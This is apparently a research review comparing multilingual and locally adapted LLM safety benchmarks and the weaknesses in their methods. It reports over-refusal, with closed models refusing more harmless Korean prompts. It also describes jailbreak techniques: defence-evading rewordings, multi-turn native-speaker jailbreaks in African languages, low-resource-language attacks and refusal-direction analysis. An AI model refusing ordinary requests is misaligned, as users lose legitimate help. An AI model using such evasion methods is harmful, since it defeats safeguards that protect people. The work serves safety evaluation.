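The mostly translated half builds on MM-SafetyBench, an English set of harmful questions paired with images. A language model searched for questions with cultural content, replaced the foreign references with Korean ones and translated everything. Only 8–10% of the questions had such content, so the rest are plain translations. For the Korean-specific half, Gemini 3 Pro drew topics from a list of 98 South Korean social issues and from posts on DCInside, a large Korean forum. People removed duplicates and errors, and another model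 wrote the questions. A third model then reworded each question in ten ways designed to get past a model's defences. Koreans checked the results but did not write the prompts.

These rewordings make up ten of every eleven Korean-specific questions, and they matter a lot. For four models, Kim and colleagues also report the unsafe rate on the plain questions alone.

| Model | Mostly translated half | Korean-specific half, plain questions only | Korean-specific half, all questions |
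|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 13.3% | 7.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 35.1% | 9.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.3% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 27B | 44.7% | 13.4% | 48.6% |

Gemma 27B appears slightly less safe on Korean content with the rewordings included, but more than three times as safe without them. Even the plain questions aren't directly comparable across the two halves, because two-thirds of the items in the mostly translated half show keywords from the request as an image, which may make them harder to refuse.

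The mix of harms accounts for most of the overall 7-point gap. In the political and religious neutrality category, the average unsafe rate was 90% in the mostly translated half and 25% in the Korean-specific half. Without that category, and with the other ten weighted equally, the averages are 32.7% and 31.5%, a gap of about 1 point.

The choice of judge matters nearly as much. Kim and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either of two judges flags it. The mostly translated half is 11.7 points worse when GPT-5 nano is the only judge, but only 0.7 points worse when Qwen3-235B is.

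Kim and colleagues rightly decline to treat the gap as an effect of Korean content, because the two halves differ in topics, images and question templates. They argue that the halves complement each other, and the results for individual categories support this. On weapons, the average unsafe rate was 40% in the mostly translated half and 57% in the Korean-specific one. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe responses to the translated weapons questions but gave them to 23.5% of the Korean-specific ones. Models failed only 0.6% of the translated questions about treating AI as human, but 21% of the Korean-specific ones. The rewordings inflate these Korean-specific rates, but a developer would still want to know about such failures.

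The team also ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating the effect of content. They took the MM-SafetyBench questions with cultural references and gave Qwen3-VL 8B both a plain Korean translation and an adapted Korean version of each. The unsafe rate was 37.4% on the translations and 40.1% on the adapted versions. This 2.7-point rise is in the same direction as the African-language results but smaller than their average. The test covered only one model, and without English versions of the adapted questions, it can't show whether the effect is specific to Korean. A separate comparison found a larger rise, from 29.4% on the original English prompts to 38.2% on adapted Korean ones, but it is less useful because both the language and the setting changed.

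### Safety filters in Southeast Asia

Many companies use filters to catch harmful requests to their language models and harmful responses from them. These filters can fail on local content for the same reasons that a model can. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested filters, and general models acting as filters, in seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Every item also exists in English, so the benchmark has all four combinations of language and content.

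The general set contains 600 items from three English benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. Annotators corrected machine translations of these items and could make the wording ruder or more natural. The benchmark also has two cultural sets. For the first, called "in-the-wild", native speakers chose topics from their own countries and wrote a safe and an unsafe prompt about them, in both English and their own language. For the second, the team listed things one should not do in each country and inserted them into three templates that ask for harmful or misleading content. They kept only the prompts that a language model did not refuse, and translators then translated these from English into the local language.

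The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. A strict setting catches more harmful prompts but flags more harmless ones. The area summarises this trade-off across all settings on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

Filters scored 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on each of the three sets. The effect of content was far larger and barely depended on language. Average scores on the template-based cultural set were 36.4 points below those on the general set in English and 36.2 points below in the Southeast Asian languages. Whatever made the cultural prompts difficult was also present in the English versions, so better Burmese or Tamil would not have helped the filters much.

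Part of the 36-point drop is an artefact of the measure. A filter that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful. The general and in-the-wild sets are balanced between safe and harmful items. But annotators often disagreed about the template-based prompts, and Tasawong and colleagues labelled these "sensitive" and counted them as safe. This lowers the share of harmful prompts, and so the score a random filter would get. For responses, they counted sensitive items as harmful, and the drop was only about 21 points. The selection filter and the disagreement over labels probably contributed to the drop as well.

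On the in-the-wild prompts, by contrast, filters scored about 6 points higher than on the translated general prompts, both in English and in the Southeast Asian languages. Tasawong and colleagues explain that the in-the-wild prompts mention local festivals, places and people but are clearly either safe or harmful. The filters handled unfamiliar names when the intent was obvious, but did poorly when recognizing the harm required knowledge of a local taboo.

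This distinction may help explain why the other benchmarks disagree. "Local content" can mean a Kenyan city in an otherwise ordinary request, which needn't be harder than a translation, or a harm that outsiders would not recognise, which often will be. But these scores are for filters, not for the language models behind them.

### When language and content change together

Some comparisons set English prompts about the West against adapted prompts in another language, with no direct translation in between. Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) report in *Pak3H* that the share of unsafe responses rose from 74.1% in English to 88.7% in an Urdu version adapted for Pakistan. They attribute the rise to Pakistani sensitivities and risks that English-centred safety training overlooks.

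The team took 12,584 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset. Six bilingual students judged that 1,828 pairs needed adapting to Pakistan and 10,553 needed only translation. The other 203 seemed too Western to adapt, though the students eventually adapted them. A translation model turned everything into Urdu, and the students corrected its output. The classifier Beaver-Dam-7B then labelled the existing answers in each language. No model produced new answers to the Urdu questions, so the data can't directly show how models behave in Urdu.

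The adapted pairs also could not account for most of the rise, because they are only 16% of the total. The classifier passed about 26% of the English pairs as safe. If it passed the same share of the pairs that the students later adapted, changing all of those safe labels to unsafe would have added only 4.2 points. The actual rise was 14.6 points, so at least 10 points must have come from pairs whose content stayed the same.

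Machine translation alone gave an even higher unsafe rate, 93.1%. The students' corrections and adaptations together lowered it by 4.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pakistani content exposed new dangers. A simpler explanation is that the classifier, trained mainly on English, flags Urdu text more readily.

Hashmat and colleagues tested whether classifier errors explained the gap by checking 300 Urdu items against matched English ones. The classifier agreed with human labels 88% of the time in Urdu and 92% in English, and they concluded that its errors were not the cause. But accuracy can be similar in two languages even when the errors run in opposite directions. At these agreement rates, false alarms in Urdu and missed harms in English could produce the entire gap.

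The team already had what they needed for a better comparison of harm, because they had reported translated and adapted items separately for helpfulness. With Llama 3 70B, English scored 5.9 points higher than Urdu on the translated instructions and 14.1 points higher on the adapted ones. Reporting harm the same way, with new model answers and the adapted questions in both English and Urdu, would have shown how much of the change came from the language and how much from the adaptation to Pakistan.

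## Experiments that change language and local content separately

Three teams have run more controlled tests by changing a harmful request's language, its local details or both. In ROK-FORTRESS, the English–Korean benchmark, each change made models' answers less harmful on average. In MSafeTemp, a dataset in 60 languages, local details usually lowered the rate of unsafe answers slightly. In LoDNA, a set of prompts in four African languages, literal translations and localized versions produced almost the same internal signals in the models. All three teams adapted English prompts, so none tested requests originally written in another language.

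### Four versions of the same request

Lee and colleagues at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute assembled 1,235 tasks on national security and public safety. The tasks cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, crime, and leaks of sensitive information about military sites and infrastructure. Of these, 739 came from FORTRESS, an earlier English benchmark, and in-house experts wrote the other 496.

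In 565 tasks, nothing ties the request to a particular country, so these have only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 mention specific places, institutions or people, and come in four versions:

- English with a US setting (the original)
- Korean with a US setting
- English with a Korean setting
- Korean with a Korean setting

Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts without AI tools. They replaced each American reference with a Korean one of similar function and scale. For example, Groom Lake, the US Air Force site also known as Area 51, became the Anheung test site. They then translated the result back into English to check that the request hadn't changed. Adapting one task took 30 to 60 minutes.

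### How the risk score works

Instead of labelling each response safe or unsafe, Lee and colleagues score how much harmful detail it contains. Each task has its own checklist of up to seven yes/no questions, such as whether the answer explains how to obtain a restricted material. Each question has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how dangerous that type of information is. Three models answer the questions by majority vote. A refusal scores 0, and any other response gets:

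risk score = 100 × (total weight of the "yes" questions) / (total weight of all questions)

Suppose a checklist has six questions with weights of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A response that gets a "yes" on one question of weight 2 and one of weight 1 scores 100 × 3/12 = 25. A model's overall score is its average across tasks.

The team uses these scores to calculate two "drops":

- Linguistic drop = score in English − score in Korean
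- Contextual drop = score with a US setting − score with a Korean setting, averaged over the two languages

A positive drop means that the Korean version produced less harm. The linguistic and contextual drops are therefore the language and content effects with their signs reversed, so a linguistic drop of 10 points is a language effect of −10 points.

### Korean prompts drew less harmful answers

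Korean details lowered risk scores, although the team had expected them to slip past safety training built around Western examples. Across 14 models, the linguistic drop averaged 10.2 points (95% interval 9.3 to 11.1) and the contextual drop averaged 4.5 points (3.8 to 5.2). On the tasks with no national setting, every model except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro had lower risk scores in Korean. Mistral Large 3 had the biggest linguistic drop, at 28 points. The average was positive in all four subject areas.

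Four of the models come from Korean companies, so unfamiliarity with Korean is not an obvious explanation for the drops. Three of the four (Naver's HyperCLOVA X, LG's K-EXAONE and Kakao's Kanana 2) also had significant linguistic drops. K-EXAONE had the largest contextual drop of any model, 12 points.

The interaction between language and setting, also calculated from the four versions, averaged +1.8 points across the models, so a Korean setting lowered the score slightly less in Korean prompts than in English ones. Ten of the 14 models had a positive interaction, which could easily be chance. Only K-EXAONE (+7.7) and Kanana 2 (+7.0) had clear interactions after a correction for testing 14 models. Lee and colleagues suggest that in such models Korean text and Korean names may be overlapping cues, so adding one to the other changes little. The two effects also overlapped in Akinode and colleagues'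 TukaBench results, though there both raised the unsafe rate.

These averages hide differences in both directions. In 1,824 cases examined by Lee and colleagues, a model refused a request in one national setting and complied with it in the other. The model refused the Korean setting in 59% of these cases and the American one in 41%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer about obtaining an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused a request about smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered the equivalent one about China and Korea. An evaluator who skipped Korean settings because they were safer on average would have missed Llama's answer.

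### Caution, scoring or weaker prompts?

Part of the drop comes from extra refusals. The table gives the share of prompts that models refused, including the harmless prompt paired with each harmful one. Closed models are those whose developers don't publish the weights.

| Version | Closed models, harmful prompts | Closed models, harmless prompts | Open models, harmful prompts | Open models, harmless prompts |
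|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US or no setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean, US or no setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

Closed models refused twice as many harmless prompts in the fully Korean version as in the original. They were more cautious about Korea in general rather than better at spotting harm, so Korean users with legitimate questions are refused more often.

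Refusals can't account for the open models' results. Their risk scores were 13.7 points lower in Korean on average, but they refused only 3.3 points more of the harmful prompts. Most of the difference must come from answers that contained less harmful detail. When Lee and colleagues left out refusals, 12 of the 14 models still had a significant linguistic drop. (This check has a possible flaw. If a model refuses the most dangerous requests more often in Korean, the answers that remain may be milder for that reason alone.)

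Scoring problems don't seem big enough to explain the result. Judges agreed less well with human labels in Korean, but the human labels themselves, collected on 97 tasks, also gave lower scores in Korean for all five models checked. Only two of those differences were significant. Korean responses had fewer than half as many characters as English ones, but each Korean character represents a whole syllable. Measured in tokens, the units of text that models process, the Korean responses were longer.

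For the open models, a better explanation is that the prompts were refined in English and became less effective when translated. To test this, the team compared how often models complied with plain one- or two-sentence versions of the prompts in each language.

| Models | Linguistic drop with the original prompts (risk score) | Linguistic drop with plain requests (compliance rate) |
|---|---|---|
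| Five closed models | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Five open models | 13.7 points | −6.0 points |
| All 14 models | 10.2 points | 0.9 points |

The effect reversed for the open models, which complied with plain requests more often in Korean than in English, consistent with the early studies of translated prompts. The closed models remained more cautious in Korean. Results for Korean companies' models varied, with drops of 15.0 points for HyperCLOVA X, 7.1 points for Kanana 2, and almost none for the other two.

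The reversal is smaller than it looks in the table because the two columns use different measures. A milder answer lowers a risk score but not a compliance rate. Refusal rates alone still reverse, with the open models going from refusing 3.3 points more often in Korean to refusing 6.0 points less often.

So the Korean drop is weak evidence of how safely an open model responds when people ask for harmful help in plain Korean. It may also understate how much harmful help a determined Korean speaker could get, since nobody refined the prompts in Korean to see what worked.

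### Generic and local names in the same template

*How I Aligned Your Model*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, covers far more languages and uses much less human labour. A language model built the paper's MSafeTemp prompts by replacing the key terms in English prompts with labelled blanks, translating the surrounding text, and filling in the blanks. An invented, harmless example of a template is "Explain how [organisation] chooses its leaders". The generic version might ask about a trade union, and the local version for Swahili might ask about COTU, Kenya's federation of trade unions.

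To make the evaluation prompts, the team put 200 requests from HarmBench into 60 languages and 500 from WildGuardMix into 44. The local names come from a "cultural card" for each language, a list of groups, institutions, events and public figures that one language model wrote and another checked. Safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages rated the prompts an average of 4.5 out of 5 for cultural fit.

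The team compared the unsafe rates of seven open models on generic and local versions, averaging over languages that had both.

| Model | HarmBench, generic | HarmBench, local | WildGuardMix, generic | WildGuardMix, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
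| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% | 5.9% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| **Average** | **6.7%** | **5.1%** | **6.4%** | **5.0%** |

Local versions clearly lowered the unsafe rate for five of the seven models on HarmBench and six of the seven on WildGuardMix. GPT-OSS-20B's rate also fell on HarmBench, but by too little to rule out chance. Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, had a higher unsafe rate on the local versions of HarmBench but a lower one on those of WildGuardMix, so the direction of the effect can depend on the requests as well as the model.

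One weakness of these comparisons is that only about 27% of the templates had a blank that a local name could sensibly fill. The generic averages are nearly identical to the averages for all templates, so they probably include many requests with no local version. If the requests that suit local names are also the ones that models refuse more readily, the local rate would be lower even if the names made no difference. English has no local versions at all, so the data can't show an interaction between language and local content either.

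A smaller test, covering two models and twelve languages, avoids the problem by using the same requests throughout. The generator could normally reword a sentence to suit a local name, so the team also produced local versions that kept the rest of the wording fixed except for grammatical agreement.

| Version | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic names | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local names, rewording allowed | 13.9% | 14.4% |
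| Local names, wording fixed | 13.1% | 13.3% |

With the wording fixed, local names raised the unsafe rate by 1.9 points for Apertus-8B and lowered it by 0.7 for Olmo. The study treats the rates as about equal, which seems fair. However, these two models had the most mixed results in the main comparison, so testing Apertus-70B, whose unsafe rate on HarmBench fell by more than half, would be more informative.

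### Equal rates with different failures

Two sets of prompts can have the same unsafe rate without exposing the same weaknesses. The ETH team measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = (requests that fail in both versions) / (requests that fail in at least one version)

Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a model fails on requests 1 to 7 when the names are generic and on requests 4 to 10 when they are local. The unsafe rate is 7% in both cases. Four requests fail in both versions and ten fail in at least one, so the index is 4/10, or 0.4. An index of 1 would mean that the model failed on the same requests in both versions.

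With the wording held constant, the index was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. Of the failures that occurred in only one version, about 45% appeared only with local names. *How I Aligned Your Model* concludes that translation alone can't reveal these failures.

That conclusion goes too far, because results also vary among generic names. On WildGuardMix, templates that failed with some fillings and not others produced 60% to 100% of a model's unsafe answers. Two batches of generic names would therefore also produce different failures. If each vulnerable request had a 60% chance of failing with any given batch, 36% would fail with both and 84% with at least one. The index would be 0.36/0.84, or 0.43, even if local names had no special effect. To test for such an effect, the team would need to calculate the index for two generic batches.

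Testing a single version of each request misses roughly half of the templates that at least one filling would break, so evaluators should test several versions. Local names are a reasonable way to vary the requests, and they also make the prompts more realistic.

### Internal refusal signals in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares literal and localized prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, the English set that also supplied the general prompts in ThaiSafetyBench. Native speakers on the research team corrected machine translations and then rewrote them to sound more like local speech.

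The published examples suggest that this mostly meant rewording. In one Swahili pair, the only change is from *bandia* ("fake") to *feki*, a word borrowed from English with the same meaning. LoDNA is therefore better understood as a test of idiom than of local content.

Oppong and colleagues looked for differences inside three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Earlier research found that harmful English prompts shift these numbers in a consistent direction, which is linked to refusal. The team calculated this shift by subtracting the average for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones. They made the same calculation in each African language and then measured how much of the English shift it contained:

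retained share = 100 × (African-language shift · English shift) / (English shift · English shift)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. For example, with lists of only two numbers, an English shift of (4, 0) and a Swahili shift of (1, 3) give a share of 100 × 4/16 = 25%. A share of 100% means the whole English signal is present, and a negative share means the shift goes in the opposite direction.

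The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Literal prompts retained slightly more of the signal than localized ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the averages were only 2.4% for literal prompts and 1.5% for localized ones. By this measure, switching from English to an African language had a much larger effect than localizing the prompt.

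A weak signal suggests that the model did not identify the request as one to refuse. It doesn't show what the model then wrote, which might be harmful advice, a refusal that arose in some other way, or nonsense. Native speakers who read the outputs found a lot of nonsense, including deflections such as Qwen's reply in French to a Twi prompt it had misidentified as Wolof.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to produce a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the internal signal. The team infers that models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, but the estimate excludes refusals worded differently, so the true refusal rate could be much higher.

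The signal may be partly an artefact, because some of the measured difference between languages may come from the different kinds of text used. The harmless English texts came from a dataset of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a translation corpus, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from a collection of instructions.

A stronger test is to alter the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that restoring the English refusal direction made a model refuse harmful Yoruba prompts again, without affecting its responses to harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction can cause refusals in an African language, but it does not establish whether a one-percentage-point difference between literal and localized prompts has any effect. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their own evidence is correlational,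 and that developers had not explicitly trained these small models to be safe in African languages.

### Why the designs disagree

Moving English prompts to an African setting raised the average unsafe rate by 11.2 points in TukaBench, but moving English prompts to a Korean setting lowered every model's risk score in ROK-FORTRESS. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both benchmarks included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and these three showed the same contrast.

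The starting prompts are a more likely cause. Most models already refused nearly all of TukaBench's original English prompts, so the unsafe rate had little room to fall. ROK-FORTRESS started from prompts that experts had refined to work in English, so almost any change was likely to weaken them. MSafeTemp compares two machine-filled versions of each template, neither of which has that advantage, and its test on matched requests found only small differences. This explanation fits the results well, but it does not account for the closed models' caution towards plain requests in Korean.

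How the prompts are adapted also matters. ROK-FORTRESS and MSafeTemp replace one name with another of the same type. TukaBench's adapted prompts also contain new material, which could have changed the result for reasons unrelated to Africa. Other benchmarks use entirely new scenarios for their local prompts, as KSAFE-MM does in its Korean-specific half. Replacing a name can test whether a model recognises a Korean agency as sensitive, but it can't introduce a new kind of harm such as *jeonse* fraud.

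Who chooses the local details may also affect the result. The Korean speakers who worked on ROK-FORTRESS looked for counterparts that played the same role in the request. MSafeTemp's names came from a language model, so they probably leave out groups that language models know little about. If models are most likely to miss the harm when they don't recognise a name, this omission would make unsafe rates lower for the local versions than for prompts by a well-informed local author. But Lee and colleagues point out that CAGE, a benchmark with model-written Korean adaptations, found higher unsafe rates for them than for direct translations. They attribute the conflict with their own results partly to CAGE's broader range of harms and simpler scoring.

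The language effect depends more on which models are tested. On HarmBench, Olmo-3.1-32B's unsafe rate rose from 0% on the original English prompts to 13.7% on the translated templates, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Lee and colleagues also reran MultiJail on 13 models. For nine of them, the unsafe rates in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by no more than 1.5 points, but for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the LoDNA study, the rate was 17.4 points higher in low-resource languages. A benchmark that tests mostly small open models will therefore tend to find a larger language effect than one that tests the leading closed models.

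All of these experiments rely on English sources, despite their differences in design. The native speakers who worked on ROK-FORTRESS and LoDNA decided how to express each request in their own languages, but the English prompt had already determined what to ask for. The experiments can help an evaluator decide whether to pay for adapting an existing English set, but they can't show whether Korean or Hausa speakers writing without an English source would think of requests that models handle worse.

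## Prompts written or spoken by native speakers

Very few studies have tested models on harmful requests first composed in a language other than English. The main dataset of this kind is Aya Red-teaming (2024), which its creators used to study safety training rather than to compare native writing with translation. Related studies used either English material that native speakers had reworked or text that nobody had addressed to a chatbot. Several of these report more harm with native material, but in each case something other than nativeness could explain much of the difference.

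### Requests composed in eight languages

Aakanksha and colleagues hired native speakers of Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish to write prompts based on a list of harm categories. The writers also supplied an English translation of each prompt, marked its kinds of harm and labelled it "global" or "local". People anywhere would recognise a global prompt as harmful, while understanding the harm in a local prompt takes some knowledge of a culture, its history or its slang. One Filipino example disparages the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out.

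About a third of the 7,419 prompts are local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English has a larger local share (42%) than Hindi (34%), so "local" does not mean non-Western. The writers labeled the prompts themselves and may have used different standards.

The team used these prompts to test Aya 23, a small multilingual model from the AI company Cohere, before and after extra safety training. They dropped Serbian and Filipino because the model did not support them, which removed the language with the most local prompts. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The table gives the results for their preferred training method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

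| Version of Aya 23 | Unsafe rate, global prompts | Unsafe rate, local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 36% | 26% |
| Trained on global examples only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Trained on local examples only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

(The first row follows from the percentage reductions in the paper. For example, local training cut the local rate by 71.1% to 7.6%, so the starting rate was 7.6/0.289, or 26.3%.)

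Local prompts drew fewer harmful answers than global ones in every version of the model, both before and after training. Aakanksha and colleagues describe global harms as slightly easier to mitigate, which is true of the relative reductions (64% for global prompts and 60% for local ones, with training on both). Training on local examples alone worked best for both kinds of prompt, so the two do not seem to be separate problems for the model. French was unusual in that its overall unsafe rate fell by 32% after training, but harmful answers to its local prompts increased.

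However, GPT-4 may have missed a lot of local harm. When native speakers checked a sample of the untrained model's answers, they rated 56.7% harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may be poorly calibrated on local examples, but they report the human ratings for both kinds of prompt together. If GPT-4 missed harm mostly in answers to the local prompts, the 10-point gap could disappear or reverse.

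### The comparison Aya makes possible

Native speakers wrote both the global and the local prompts, so the table above compares prompts by content. Comparing native prompts with translated ones requires the paper's control set, the English writers' prompts machine-translated into the other languages. A model can therefore be tested in French on either 813 prompts written by French speakers or 987 translated from English.

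The paper does not directly compare the unsafe rates on the two sets, but it reports that training on both kinds of harm cut the unsafe rate by 54.7% on the translated set and by 60% to 64% on the natively written one. An evaluator with only the translations would have thought the training slightly less effective. The difference could easily come from the English writers' choice of topics.

Researchers could run a better test by using the writers' own English translations and giving models both the French writers' and the English writers' prompts in both languages. This would separate the effect of the language from the effect of the topics. Any remaining difference would combine the benefit of native wording with any special difficulty of French topics in French, so the test wouldn't isolate native writing, but it would come closer than anything published so far. With about 900 prompts on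 each side and unsafe rates near 30%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about six percentage points in a single language. It would also need newer models, since Aya 23 has only 8 billion parameters and is more than two years old.

Even in this dataset, the model did not always receive the prompts as written. The Hindi writers used the Latin alphabet, as many Hindi speakers do online, and the team converted their prompts with Google Translate before testing. This may have made the prompts easier for the model to process, but it removed the Latin spelling, which a translated set would also lack.

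### Live conversations in four African languages

A more recent paper, *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), reports that conversations led by native speakers produced a harmful response 75.82% of the time, compared with 59.84% for automatically translated prompts. The difference suggests that native speakers matter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the speakers did not choose what to ask.

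The study began with English transcripts of conversations in which human testers had obtained harmful answers over several messages. The team used Google Translate to translate them into Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Swahili, and kept 55 conversations whose translations scored well on automatic quality measures. In the automated test, a program sent the messages to each model in a fixed order, regardless of how the model replied.

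In the live test, each native speaker received the machine-translated opening message, corrected it and sent it. The speaker then continued for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies but keeping the original goal, and could refer to the first five English messages. The opening prompts were therefore edited translations, and the requests still came from the English transcripts.

A person who can react to a refusal has an advantage over a fixed list of messages in any language. Marx and Dunaiski also ran live sessions in English, where there was no translation to repair, so the English gain roughly measures the effect of adapting to refusals. Subtracting it from the gains in the other languages gives a rough estimate of the effect of using native rather than translated prompts.

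| Language | Fixed messages | Live speakers | Gain (points) | Gain minus the English gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | 15.3 | – |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.0 | +4.7 |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.7 | −2.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.3 | −3.0 |
| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | 1.0 | −14.3 |
| **Average without English** | **56.6%** | **68.1%** | **11.5** | **−3.8** |

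The average gain in the four African languages was 3.8 points smaller than the gain in English. Swahili accounts for most of this difference, and its live figure comes from one speaker and 30 conversations. Excluding Swahili raises the average gain only to 15.0 points, almost the same as in English.

Only Afrikaans gained more than English, and its extra 4.7 points may reflect which speakers took part. The study had three speakers per language, except for Swahili, and their individual success rates ranged from 79% to 94% in English, 37% to 74% in isiXhosa and 29% to 79% in isiZulu. Some speakers did worse than the fixed messages.

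The subtraction assumes that adaptivity adds the same number of points in every language, which may be wrong. English started at 72.73%, so it had less room to rise, but adjusting for this doesn't help the case for nativeness. Live speakers closed 56% of the remaining gap to 100% in English and 65% in Afrikaans, but only 25% in isiZulu, 23% in isiXhosa and 3% in Swahili. A stronger objection is that models with poor isiXhosa or isiZulu may give replies that are of little use even to a skilled speaker. In that case, native phrasing could have a benefit that doesn't show up in these figures.

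The two tests also differed in other ways:

- The automated averages cover seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was generally the safest. The live sessions used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok.
- The speakers labelled their own conversations, whereas the labels in the automated test relied on translating the answers back into English.

Comparing with English removes part of these differences, since the English speakers used the same three models and also labelled their own conversations.

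The headline figures also exaggerate the overall gain. The 59.84% is the plain average of the five languages. The same average for live speakers is 72.1%, so the gain is about 12 points, rather than the 16 implied by the reported 75.82%. The 75.82% may pool all the conversations, which would give more weight to languages with more of them. The paper's conclusion gives a third figure, 77.08%.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. Poor translation probably lowered some of the automated rates, but it can't be the main reason live speakers did better, because the gain was larger in English than in three of the four other languages. The format of the test seems to matter far more. When the team sent 47 translated MultiJail prompts as single messages, only one of the seven models had an unsafe rate above 10% in any language. The comparison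 is loose, because those requests were different and the longer conversations had each already succeeded against at least one model. It still suggests that a developer who tests only single prompts, native or translated, will miss much of what a persistent user could obtain.

### Nigerian prompts that began in English

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 400 harmful prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages. Native speakers judged the answers, which is a strength, but the team wrote all the prompts in English first. They adapted 172 from existing English datasets and composed the other 228 about Nigerian scenarios, such as political rumours on WhatsApp. A linguist then corrected Google's Yoruba translations, and a native speaker translated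 the prompts into Pidgin by hand.

The study can therefore compare the same Nigerian content across languages. Averaged over the six models, the unsafe rate was 26% in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is hard to interpret because some models barely understood the prompts. Qwen3 32B had an unsafe rate of 1% in Yoruba but showed understanding of only 8% of the requests. The Pidgin figure is more informative because most models understood Pidgin better. Four of the six models had unsafe rates 5 to 15 percentage points higher in Pidgin than in English. Prompts about ethnic and other cultural stereotypes had the highest unsafe rate in Pidgin, at 44%.

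Anyanwu and colleagues break down their results by model, language and harm category. A further split between the 172 adapted prompts and the 228 new ones would show whether local authors thought of requests that models handle worse. It would also be one of the few such comparisons to use human judges throughout.

### Where the claim about translated data comes from

Papers that argue for native data often cite PolygloToxicityPrompts, a 2024 collection of web text by Jain, Kumar and colleagues. Ning and colleagues, for example, cite it for the claim that translated data elicits significantly less toxicity than native data, which they give as a reason for collecting their own native data. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than their wording suggests.

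To make the prompts, Jain and colleagues took documents from large web archives and cut each one in half. A model continued the first half, and Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. A model's main score is its average toxicity over ten continuations of each prompt. Nobody asks the model for anything in this test, so it can score badly just by continuing a rude post in the same tone.

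The team compared the PolygloToxicityPrompts passages with two translated sets. RTP-LX contains about 1,000 English web prompts that people translated into 28 languages with attention to culture, plus 50 to 100 extra prompts for some languages. The other set was a machine-translated sample from WildChat, a collection of real, mostly English messages to ChatGPT. The PolygloToxicityPrompts passages drew more toxic continuations than either translated set, but the sets differ in much more than translation.

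| | PolygloToxicityPrompts | RTP-LX | WildChat sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Web documents | Web text | Messages to ChatGPT |
| What the model receives | First half of a document | A short opening passage | The whole message |
| Length | About 400 tokens on average | Up to 128 words and punctuation marks in the English source | As the user wrote it |
| Mix of toxicity | Equal numbers at four levels | All available prompts | Spread over the same four levels |

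Length is a problem in the comparison with RTP-LX because a longer toxic passage gives a model more to imitate. The mix of toxicity may be another problem, since the team balanced its own prompts by toxicity but used RTP-LX as it was. Across the study, the toxicity of a prompt and of its continuation had a correlation of 0.49, so a set with more toxic prompts will tend to produce higher scores.

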